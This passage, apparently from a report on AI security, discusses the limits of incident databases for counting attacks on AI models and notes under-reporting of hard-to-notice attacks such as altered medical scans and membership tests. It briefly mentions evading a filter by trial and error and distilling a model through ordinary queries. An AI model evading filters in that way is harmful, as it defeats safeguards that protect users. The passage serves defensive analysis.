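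Recent incident collections are large but cannot show how often attackers use each method. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including failures and misuse as well as attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) assembled 7,714 entries and could classify 6,639 of them. About 95% of the classified entries came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which can include flaws that nobody has exploited. When the study applied its categories to 46 incidents that other experts had selected, only 26% of the label assignments matched.

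Counting the threats collected in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* partly measures what researchers choose to study, because 55 of the 93 threats come from research papers and only 38 from incident databases. A language model extracted the attack methods from the papers.

Under-reporting could hide attacks, especially ones that are hard to notice. A slightly altered scan looks normal, and the wrong diagnosis it causes looks like an ordinary mistake. A membership test leaves only a few queries in a log. If each such attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that 100 attacks all stayed hidden. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, disruptive attacks than against rare or hidden ones.

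Vendors' disclosure policies also affect what outsiders report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared the policies of 47 AI vendors with 320 incidents linked to those vendors. If a policy excludes a type of attack, researchers have less reason to report such attacks to the vendor, and the attacks may never reach a public database.

The slogan about gradients applies best to evasion. If Anthropic's account of large-scale distillation is right, companies asked Claude ordinary questions and then used gradients to train their own models on its answers. An attacker who evades a filter by trial and error also exploits the filter's sensitivity without calculating anything. These simple tactics are compatible with the argument that useful properties expose a model, but they suggest that hospitals should test their models against simple attacks before complicated ones.
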